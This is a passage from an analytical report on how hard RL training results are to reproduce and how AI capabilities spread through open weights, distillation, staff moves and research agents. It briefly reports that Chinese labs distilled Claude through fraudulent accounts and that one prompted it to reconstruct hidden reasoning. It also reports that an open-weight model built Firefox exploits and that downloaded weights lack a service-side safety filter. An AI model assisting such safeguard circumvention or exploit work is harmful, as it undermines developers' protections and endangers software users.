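| Echo | Qwen3-8B | 8 | Plain GRPO rose from 25.4 to 30.8 percent. Echo's own method crashed at step 23 | A software error, and 6,170 of the original 8,770 tasks are unpublished |
| slime coding agent | Qwen3.6-35B | 64 in the official version | The team never ran it | No container service and no training tasks |
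| Polar | Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | Reward went up and down, and the team gave up | Stuck agents, hanging updates, memory shortages and numerical errors |
| tau-bench, retail | Qwen3-4B | 4 | Rose from 73.9 to 79.1 percent, then paused | About 20 minutes per step, mostly spent waiting for an outside model that played the customer |
| Search-R1 | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | Steady improvement | The model kept writing after its search query had ended, until the team fixed the bug |

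The Endless Terminals result agrees well with the original paper, in which the same model rose from 10.7 to 53.3 percent. The log's team used the published tasks and the paper's algorithm, so this was close to a rerun. It tested the model on 192 tasks that it had set aside itself, which may explain the different starting score. Training was cheap. At about 8.5 minutes per step, 550 steps take

550 × 8.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 78 hours

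on four GPUs.

The team did not repeat the paper's harder test, Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 human-written tasks. On that test, Gandhi and colleagues' version of this model improved only from 2.2 to 3.4 percent, or by about one task. The log therefore confirms that the model learns the kind of task it practises, but provides no evidence that the skill carries over to other terminal work.

Echo is a follow-up to Endless Terminals that also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. At the one point where the team could compare the two methods, Echo led plain GRPO by 27.9 to 24.2 percent, and the team took this as consistent with the original claim. But each score came from four attempts at 60 tasks, which gives a standard error of roughly

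√(0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 240) ≈ 2.8 points

if the attempts are independent. Echo's lead could easily be chance, and even the 5-point gain from plain GRPO is uncertain.

Polar's failure is weak evidence against the original recipe, because the team changed so much of it. The team used a 4-billion-parameter model instead of a 32-billion-parameter one, and 293 tasks instead of 4,500. It also cut the learning rate to a tenth of the original to deal with numerical errors.

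The team concludes that RL itself can be reproduced and that infrastructure is the hard part. Endless Terminals and Search-R1 support this. Search-R1, whose environment is only a search program on the same machine, gave the team the least trouble. But slime never ran and Polar never ran properly, so the team can't rule out problems with their algorithms.

### What the largest open projects released

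INTELLECT-3 is among the largest of these projects. Prime Intellect took GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, and trained it on 512 H200 GPUs over two months:

512 GPUs × 2 months ÷ 12 months per year ≈ 85 GPU-years,

if every GPU ran throughout. This includes fine-tuning and test runs. The result beat Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model on all six benchmarks in the report, for example by 90.8 to 84.6 percent on AIME 2024. An outside team had thus outdone the lab that built the base model, at least on these tests.

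The six tests, however, cover maths, science, general knowledge and self-contained programming problems. None involves repairing a repository, so the scores don't show how much the software environments helped. The model also learned from many solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 before RL began, so distillation may account for part of its lead.

| Project | Tasks for software agents | Released | Kept private or not known to be public |
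|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | More than 20,000 container images with repositories installed | Weights, training code, recipe and environments | The container system, which Prime Intellect runs as a cloud service, and Z.ai's pre-training data |
| GLM-5 | More than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages | Weights and the slime training library | The environments |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub | Weights | The tasks and training code |
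| Endless Terminals | 3,255 generated tasks | Task-generating code and 2,492 tasks | The remaining tasks, though anyone can generate more |

The Chinese developers' reports are useful mainly as descriptions of method. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, explains how the company filtered real bug reports and built working environments from thousands of repositories. Anyone can follow the same steps, but they would have to install the software and discard broken tasks themselves. For example, Z.ai's training library, slime, was public, but according to the log, its coding example specified only the format of the training data.

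Prime Intellect also runs the Environments Hub, where anyone can publish an environment as an installable package. The Hub had more than 500 environments when INTELLECT-3 came out, and INTELLECT-3 had used only a small share of them. By June 2026 it had over 2,500 from more than 400 contributors, according to Prime Intellect (2026). The count does not measure quality. A lab researcher told Barber and Denain that people often use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, leaving "a large amount of useless bad environments out there".

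### Who buys environments, and who can't

Estimates of what labs spend on environments differ widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that the company spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expects labs' spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both could be right, since the first figure is a plan and the second an estimate of existing contracts, but even a fivefold rise from $50 million would reach only $250 million. Wing VC also has a stake in the market, as a backer of the environment builder Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

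Sellers of environments include more than 35 start-ups, by Kourabi and Patel's count, and older data companies such as Surge and Mercor. 周 (2026) reports in *揭秘Mercor* that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91 percent of it from model developers. That total covers many kinds of training data, so it doesn't measure spending on environments. About two thirds of it went to contractors, so human labour still makes up most of the price of Mercor's data.

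Most of the start-ups keep their environments closed and supply them to labs under exclusive contracts, according to Kourabi and Patel. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five. Labs evidently pay this premium to keep good tasks from their rivals, or at least to keep their own priorities secret. Prime Intellect warned when it launched its hub that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and closed. The worry is reasonable, but the company also sells training services to people who use open environments.

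Exclusive contracts restrict access to particular environments more than they restrict the ability to make similar ones, because a vendor can use the same staff and methods for its next customer. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* summarises a Forbes report on standardised datasets that vendors can sell to several buyers, and a ChinaTalk investigation that found signs of Mercor selling software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Mercor now plans to open an office in Asia to win more customers, including Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A wealthy lab can therefore usually buy environments similar to a rival's.

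Universities and small companies mostly can't afford to buy specialist-written tasks for training software agents. Mercor, which sells such tasks, reports that training a large Qwen model on 1,928 of them raised its success rate on a separate 480-task benchmark from 16.1 to 27.3 percent. At $200 to $2,000 each, those tasks would cost about $400,000 to $3.9 million before any training. The result comes from a seller, but it suggests that even a fairly small set of good tasks can help a strong model.

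Some environments are never sold. Barber and Denain heard that labs were building more of them in-house, partly to keep their training plans confidential. Companies such as Cursor, which makes a code editor, can also build tasks from records of how their customers work.

### Will environments stay scarce?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* that labs will need far more environments than they have. They write for Mechanize, and their essay ends by advertising jobs building environments, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They say DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 maths problems, which would take a person about six years to solve, working non-stop at five minutes per problem. Raising RL computation a thousandfold, to match the pre-training of a leading model, would then require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks.

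The starting figure is doubtful. The 208,000 questions implied by R1-Zero's settings would lower the total to around 2,000 years. The calculation also assumes that labs will reuse each task about as often as DeepSeek did. Still, even 2,000 years of tasks would be far too expensive to write by hand at current prices.

Barnett and colleagues propose a solution that could make environments cheaper. They would give a model a detailed specification of an existing program and train it to write a new program that behaves identically. Existing software would supply both the tasks and the correct behaviour, although they admit that writing thorough tests would still take a lot of engineering.

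Language models can already do much of the work of building environments and tests for simpler tasks. In Endless Terminals, a model writes each task, a container and the tests, and a program checks that the container works and that the tests fail before the task is done. OpenAI's o3 then tries each task 16 times, and only the tasks it solves at least once, about half, are kept. *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) cites seven projects from the same year that generate terminal environments from scratch. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) instead rebuilds the workspace from recordings of agents' past attempts, then creates new tasks in it. If this works well, a company that publishes recordings of its agents' attempts may also reveal much of the environment the agents worked in.

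Environments for ordinary coding and command-line work are unlikely to remain a private asset for long, because the raw material is public, a program can check the answers, and several groups have published their methods. XLand was different because outsiders had no public supply of similar worlds.

Private environments should keep their value longer in professional work, such as preparing a financial analysis or updating a company's customer records. Vendors pay experts to decide what counts as a good result, and the most realistic tasks come from customer data that outsiders don't have. Barber and Denain found that demand in this area was growing quickly. Automatic generation also works poorly for very hard tasks, because the o3 filter removes every task o3 can't solve, including the valid ones that would be most useful for training a stronger model.

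The biggest uncertainty is whether generated tasks teach skills that carry over to other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B gained 43 points on Endless Terminals' own tasks and about one point on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Small models may be too weak for the harder test, or the generated tasks may be too narrow. A lab could find out by training copies of one strong model on equal numbers of bought and generated tasks, then testing both on work that neither set covers. No lab is known to have published this comparison, though 硅星人 reports that Chinese labs have begun running experiments to see which purchased data helps.

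## What the cases share and who can use a scaling result

Outsiders have faced a different mix of obstacles in each of the seven cases. The compute figures in this table cover only successful runs, and device-years on different processors are only roughly comparable.

| Case | What the lab withheld | Who tried to rebuild it | Time from publication | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | XLand, the code and the teacher models | Two teams that built substitute worlds | Under one year (2D), nearly two (3D) | Original: 6 device-years. Longest grid-world run: 24 GPU-days | Substitutes only |
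| AlphaZero | Code and weights | Facebook, volunteers, David Wu at Jane Street | Up to 18 months | Original, for Go: 19 to 178 TPU-years. Facebook: 74 GPU-years. KataGo: 1.4 | Reimplementation, and probably a capability match |
| OpenAI Five | Training software and weights | No known outside team | – | OpenAI's Rerun: 154 GPU-years, plus CPUs | Rerun by OpenAI only |
| AlphaStar | Training code and weights | Tencent, inspir.ai | About a year | Original: 46 device-years. Tencent: 22 GPU-years | Partial reimplementation, with one race on one map |
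| AlphaChip | Google's TPU blocks and the source code of two components | University of California, San Diego | Two years, then four | San Diego: 0.1 GPU-years for one large design | Close to a rerun, on public designs, without the claimed advantage |
| Reasoning models | o1: almost everything. R1: training data and code | DeepSeek, then ByteDance, StepFun and others | Four months for o1, two for DeepSeek's smaller experiment | R1-Zero and R1, final runs: 17 GPU-years | Capability match with o1 on AIME, and with DeepSeek's smaller experiment |
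| Software agents | In-house and exclusively licensed environments | Prime Intellect, and a team running open recipes | No single starting date | INTELLECT-3: 85 GPU-years. Endless Terminals: 0.04 | Near-rerun of one small public recipe |

### What stopped outsiders

Given as many processors as the original lab, an outside team trying to rebuild AlphaZero would have lacked little except a few settings. To rebuild AdA, the same team would still have needed XLand, and to rebuild AlphaChip, it would have needed the TPU blocks. For OpenAI Five, it would have needed training software and a design that took OpenAI ten months to find. For reasoning models, it could have started from public weights but would have had to work out training details that DeepSeek left out. For software agents, it would have had to build or buy the environments.

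Compute was therefore the main barrier only for AlphaZero, though it was also a large one in Dota 2 and StarCraft II. A shortage of compute makes it harder to fill in settings that a paper omits. Facebook could test values for AlphaZero's missing settings, but a team with a handful of GPUs could hardly have done so. A team with less compute may also need a different method. DeepMind's league for AlphaStar stopped working as intended when Tencent shrank it.

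Most of the teams that came close to reproducing these systems were at companies. Universities helped to build DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, but they worked with ByteDance and StepFun. The UC San Diego team is the main exception, and it had Google's code and, later, a checkpoint. Volunteers succeeded with Go and chess, where the environment was free and exact.

However, a free and exact environment is not enough to make a result easy to reproduce outside major industrial labs. Maths problems with known answers are as easy to obtain as the rules of chess, yet the teams that matched DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter experiment had company backing. AlphaZero's training suited home computers, whereas DAPO needed a GPU cluster and another company's base model.

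A case outside RL fits the same pattern. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of DeepMind's release of AlphaFold 2. The team knew only the outline of DeepMind's design. They trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 GPUs, or about 5 GPU-years, and it scored about 80 percent on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. The known protein structures used to train such programs are public.

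Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since teams that fail seldom publish.

### Does a scaling result mainly help its publisher?

In early 2023, the blog post *Parameter scaling comes for RL maybe* discussed two new DeepMind papers in which RL agents improved as their models grew. Until then, larger models had generally not helped in RL and had sometimes done worse. The post noted that AdA, the subject of one of the papers, relied heavily on earlier DeepMind work, and asked how many outside teams could reproduce something like it "to take advantage of its scaling laws".

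The question suggests an argument that a published scaling result chiefly helps its publisher:

1. The result shows that more compute or a larger model pays off.
2. Using it requires the same environment, recipe and hardware.
3. The publisher already has all of these, and its rivals do not.

The evidence that scaling helps usually covers a narrower range of conditions than it appears to. AdA's larger models needed a teacher and varied landscapes, and the ScaleRL curve covers one starting model and one set of problems. Any lab that changes one of these conditions, including the lab that published the result, has to measure the benefit again.

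Whether outsiders need the publisher's environment depends on the experiment. The other DeepMind paper introduced DreamerV3, an agent that learns to predict its environment and trains its policy on imagined outcomes. Its models ranged from 8 million to 200 million parameters, and the larger ones learned faster and reached higher scores. DeepMind tuned the settings on two benchmarks and left them unchanged for the others. The charts on model size cover only two Atari games, so the scaling evidence is much more limited than AdA's. But anyone can obtain those games, so outsiders can check the result and build on it.

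Evidence on the recipe comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, who analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted

ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + b · log C + period + developer + remainder

where y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and C is its training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures a company's own advantage. Ten times as much compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, which would take a model from 50 to about 69 percent.

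Compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance in the earliest period and 88 percent in the latest, when the top model was GPT-4.5. Among smaller models, companies' methods mattered far more. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much.

If this pattern also held for RL, a rival with enough hardware could manage without much of the publisher's recipe, while a small team would depend on it. But Mertens and colleagues calculated compute from model size and training text, so their figures leave out RL. Their developer term also combines the benefit of a better method with that of a stronger teacher model.

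The claim that only the publisher has the means is the weakest part of the argument. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five best-resourced labs together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other companies therefore own a lot of hardware, although much of it is used for other work.

The publisher may also have less hardware than its rivals. DeepSeek published GRPO and the R1 recipe, and labs with far more compute could then apply them at a larger scale. Epoch AI argues that labs with the most compute can generally copy innovations from those with less, especially when the work is open. A scaling result is most useful to whoever has spare hardware and access to a suitable environment. For AdA that was DeepMind, but for R1 it could well have been DeepSeek's competitors.

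### Do rivals catch up more cheaply?

Rivals can learn where to invest even from a result that nobody can reproduce. OpenAI published charts for o1 without revealing its method, yet DeepSeek had caught up with o1 on AIME four months later. Epoch AI reports a second-hand account that Anthropic replicated the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. These labs may already have been working on similar ideas, so the timing does not show how much OpenAI's charts helped.

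Copying also tends to cost less than inventing. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original development and took 70 percent as long. For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper, often because the innovator had experience that its patents did not reveal.

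The saving could be much larger in AI, where most of the compute goes into finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final training runs of released models. A rival that knew every detail in advance could in principle save the other 90 percent. OpenAI's Rerun, which had the finished design, code and environment, used about a fifth of the original project's compute.

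Actual followers don't seem to save nearly that much. The final runs of the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai took 22.6 and 12.3 percent of their research compute, so both still used most of it for experiments and other preparation. Excluding video models from MiniMax's final runs lowers its share to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because they have only three companies and wide margins of error. But it does suggest that a rival who knows a method works still has to run many experiments to get it working.

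Later methods may also need less compute, as KataGo did. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper training. More teams can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), but every team also gets more from its existing budget (the performance effect), so the biggest spender stays ahead. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, and large labs benefited from the same improvements as everyone else.

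The leader's advantage shrinks when there is little left to gain, as on AIME and other tests with a maximum score.

Large labs may even benefit more from new methods. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, they could account for a gain of less than a hundredfold. Most of the rest came from methods that help more as compute grows. For example, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of the older LSTM network to reach one level of accuracy, but only 1/29 to reach a higher one. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

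This bias towards scale may not be permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scales because the field was scaling up. KataGo shows what a small team can find when it looks for savings at its own scale. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) adds that improvements kept secret would slow smaller developers, but these developers would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared.

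A publisher's lead can be short in any case. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, measured on an index that combines many tests.

### What universities can run

Four months is too short for most university groups to repeat a large experiment. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. A researcher could typically use four GPUs for a few days at a time. About 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing, and 41 percent had clusters that could not spread one job over several machines. The survey was small and recruited partly through Twitter and word of mouth, but a larger study had a similar result. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found a median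 of four GPUs per accepted paper at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024.

Here is how long some of the runs in the earlier cases would take on four processors of the original type, if speed depended only on their number:

| Run | Original processors and time | Time on four |
|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals, outside run | 4 H100s for 78 hours | 3 days |
| AlphaChip on MemPool Group, San Diego | 8 GPUs for 113 hours | 9 days |
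| KataGo, 2019 | 27 V100s for 19 days | 4 months |
| One 16,000-hour ScaleRL comparison | 16,000 GPU-hours | 5½ months |
| AdA and its teacher | 64 TPUs for 5 weeks | 1½ years |
| R1-Zero and R1, final runs | 147,000 GPU-hours | 4 years |
| TStarBot-X | 144 V100s for 57 days | 5½ years |
| INTELLECT-3 | 512 H200s for 2 months | 21 years |

The largest models would not even fit into the memory of four GPUs. The table also leaves out failed runs, as papers often do. Hao and colleagues compared 140 papers with what their first authors reported and found that 46 percent of these authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated. Some explained that they had left experiments out of the final version.

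Good software can make up for some missing hardware. Pythia-1B, a small language model, originally took 64 GPUs three days to train. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short timed tests that four A100s could train it in 18 days with the best combination of memory-saving methods, or in 41 days with default settings. The 18-day run would use less than half the original GPU time. They released their code, so other groups don't have to repeat the search for the best combination.

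Public programmes offer more, but they divide it among many users. Allen and Taufer report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) that the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. It is not clear from the award how much computing time researchers will get. An older programme, ACCESS, has served more than 2,000 institutions, but its current funding ends in 2027. Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on such national systems.

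Individual public clusters vary enormously in size. New York's Empire AI, which several universities share, had 96 H100s in its first phase, according to CMSWire's *Universities woefully under-resourced for AI research fight for change*, and New York University alone had 19 requests to use them. Khandelwal and colleagues cite a Swiss initiative with 10,000 H100s for the country's universities. In one week, that many GPUs could provide

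10,000 GPUs × 7 days ÷ 365 days per year ≈ 192 GPU-years,

more than OpenAI's Rerun used. A public cluster can therefore be large enough for all the runs in the table, but a research group would need permission to take over much of it and engineers who could keep a job of that size running.

### What Yi Tay lost and kept on leaving Google

In *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness*, Yi Tay describes moving from Google to Reka, a start-up that trains language models. At Google, Tay could access data and processors from anywhere through the company's internal systems for scheduling jobs, managing experiments and storing files. One 20-billion-parameter model trained there for a month without failing after someone accidentally left the job running.

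Reka rented clusters with hundreds to thousands of chips from several providers. Some clusters failed every few hours because of bad cabling or faulty GPUs. Others had such slow storage that saving a checkpoint could time out, and some providers deleted checkpoints by mistake. Clusters with the same model of GPU could differ greatly, and Reka had almost no way to tell in advance. The team had to write monitoring and checkpointing tools and install its own file system. Tay also gave up Google's training code, which had little support outside the company and was unfamiliar to colleagues who had not worked there.

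Tay and several colleagues still had their judgement. A large lab can test settings on small models, then retest the best ones at several larger sizes. Reka could not afford this, so the team changed many things at once and relied on instinct. It needed only a few short test runs before training its 7- and 21-billion-parameter models. Tay credits experience from previous jobs, and says that Reka matched Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in less than a year.

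This is a founder's account of a successful company, mostly about general training rather than RL. Still, it separates two things usually grouped together as "expertise": the infrastructure, which stayed at Google, and the engineers' sense of which settings to try, which they took with them. A start-up without such people would have needed more test runs, and therefore more compute, to reach the same models.

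Much of what outsiders lack can be written down, such as settings, datasets and code. Others were able to repeat DAPO's result from its files, but written instructions are not always enough, as San Diego's trouble with pre-training AlphaChip and the abandoned Polar run show.

People can write down some of this skill later. Newcomers can learn from logs of failed runs and lists of implementation details which symptoms to look for and what may have caused them. These records are less useful for problems specific to one cluster. At Reka, nearly every cluster needed its own fixes, so even engineers who had trained large models before had to work out new ones.

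## How capabilities spread when training is hard to reproduce

At Reka, experienced engineers had to find new fixes for almost every cluster before they could train a model on it. Using the finished model requires none of those fixes. A capability, such as solving competition maths or finding flaws in software, can therefore spread without the ability to create it. That ability requires environments, software, hardware and people, and whoever has it can build the next, better model. The obstacles in the seven cases slow the spread of this ability much more than they slow the spread of capabilities.

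### Released weights

Releasing a model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately. Anyone with suitable hardware can run or fine-tune the model, and the developer cannot undo the release. Recipients learn much less about how to train a successor, because developers often release weights without the training data or code, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue. Some of these skills are dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. An attacker could use this model without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

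People who download a model's weights do not always get its safeguards. DeepSeek's own service compares users' messages with a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a second model, which decides whether to withdraw the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 questions about topics such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that 25.2 percent of the answers were unsafe without this filter and 8.5 percent with it, though the filter also raised the share of refusals from 5.6 to 27.3 percent. People who download R1 get it without the filter, and DeepSeek advises them to add a similar one but cannot require it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, gave unsafe answers 22 percent of the time in the same test, so keeping weights private does not guarantee safer answers.

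### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated how long ago the best closed model had scored no higher. The gap averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

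The gap in months depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It uses a generous rule, counting an open model as caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the two models are hard to tell apart. If Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average gap would be six months.

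| What Epoch AI measured | Period or date of publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true gap could be larger than the index suggests, for two reasons. First, open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two kinds of test and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for that would raise Epoch's estimate from four months to nearly eight, though the two analyses use different data. Second, closed labs do not always release their best models, and Epoch can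 only score models with enough public results.

Private tests might also exaggerate the gap. Testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions confidential, and bugs in the hosting can lower a model's score.

How quickly open models appear to catch up with closed ones can depend heavily on the test. R1 matched o1 on AIME after four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found that no open model had caught up with o1 after 11 months on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. An open model can therefore match a closed one on a prominent benchmark quite quickly and still lack much of the skill behind that result.

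### Why copying outputs works

Distillation can pass on a capability even if the developer keeps the weights private, because the student model needs only the teacher's answers. DeepSeek compared distillation directly with RL, using Qwen2.5-32B as the starting point for both. It trained one model with RL and fine-tuned the other on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1.

| Test | Trained with RL | Distilled from R1 |
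|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model came within about seven points of R1 on AIME, with a twentieth of the parameters. DAPO's improvements to RL training brought the same base model to 50 percent, still more than 20 points below the distilled model.

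Distillation avoids most of the problems in the earlier cases. In RL, a 10,000-token answer gets a single score, and the policy learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group fails. In distillation, the student learns to predict each of the teacher's tokens, so an answer of the same length gives it 10,000 small corrections, even on a problem it has never solved. The dataset is also fixed, so the team doesn't need an environment or a reward and doesn't have to keep a sampler and a trainer in agreement.

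*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that distillation has the further advantage of expanding the set of problems a model can solve. Given many attempts at each problem, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from R1 could solve problems that the base model could not, while RL mostly made the base model better at finding solutions it could already produce occasionally. The comparison used only one distilled model, and the RL runs were far smaller than a leading lab's, so longer RL may well expand the set too.

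Distillation saves resources only for the follower, because someone had to train R1 first. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL. A team that only distils has to wait for a better teacher model. Distillation is also harder when the teacher's developer hides its raw reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, because the student is then trained on the conclusions without most of the steps.

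### The distillation dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, many of them run through services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
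|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |

DeepSeek worked around hidden reasoning by prompting Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produces usable training data, although the steps may differ from those that led to the original answer. Distillers also have to keep up with new versions of the model they copy. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

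Other uses fall somewhere between copying a capability and acquiring the ability to create it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, so that Claude's grades served as the reward in DeepSeek's own RL. Distillers may also use a model to generate tens of thousands of RL tasks. A company that does either still has to run its own training, but it doesn't have to build every environment and scoring rule itself.

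Distillation is common in the industry, and Fortune (2026) asked where standard practice ends. Anthropic's post describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that labs routinely apply to their own models, so its complaint is mainly about the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of its model by competitors. Ordinary web pages, DeepSeek's earlier explanation for the OpenAI answers in V3-Base's training data, could not account for the traffic Anthropic describes.

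Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through IP addresses, payment methods and account data, and that some of this matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the attribution.

The further claim that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models is harder to establish from the numbers. R1-Zero's training produced 32 × 16 = 512 answers per step. If DeepSeek had used all 150,000 exchanges to grade answers, they would have covered

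150,000 ÷ 512 ≈ 293 steps

out of 10,400. A small amount of good data can still help a lot at the right stage, and MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are a different matter. But the count alone cannot show how much either company's models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these labs and supports export controls on chips. It argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are, and that distilling on this scale itself takes advanced chips.

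### People and independent rediscovery

Staff who leave a lab take with them the ability to create new models, which others can't get directly from a model's weights or outputs. Yi Tay took such experience from Google to Reka, and Yi Wu worked on both OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment and its later repetition with SRL. Nobody can tell how much either person's experience contributed, because no comparable team worked without it. Capabilities also spread slowly this way, one person at a time, and the process favours employers that already have the processors an expert needs.

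To rediscover a method independently, a lab needs nothing from the original team except the news that something works. DeepSeek's best evidence for this is its successful RL run on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced o1. The model's original training data could not have contained o1's answers, so RL can produce o1's kind of reasoning without a reasoning model to copy. But DeepSeek ran the experiment after o1 was public, and a company trying it earlier would not have known it was worth the compute.

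### AI agents that do the rebuilding

Much of the work of reproducing a system is programming and debugging, which AI agents increasingly do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of tasks delegated by its staff that agents completed without help. Between March and October 2026, that share rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over this period, so some of the gain may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate.

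*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed about 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. Both kinds of work matter for reproduction. Watching a run for quiet failures took Matthew Rahtz months. Inference software also generates the rollouts in RL, and tiny errors in it can ruin training.

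A whole reproduction is a long chain of such tasks. If an agent completed each with a probability of 0.46, and the outcomes were independent, it would get through five in a row with a probability of

0.46⁵ ≈ 0.02.

This figure greatly understates how useful agents are to a team that already has the expertise, because someone who notices which step failed can have it redone. A team without the expertise may miss the failure, since a broken RL program often seems to be working. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgement.

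OpenAI's figures come from work by its own staff, who had its code and experts at hand. An outsider's agent would often have to start from a paper. It might write a version of XLand or the training software for Dota 2, since both are mainly programming, but it could not produce Google's TPU blocks or supply the processors for a run the size of AlphaZero's.

Cost is another limit. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median rate comes to

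$2,400 × 250 = $600,000

per researcher. Most academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no budget for cloud computing at all. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models.

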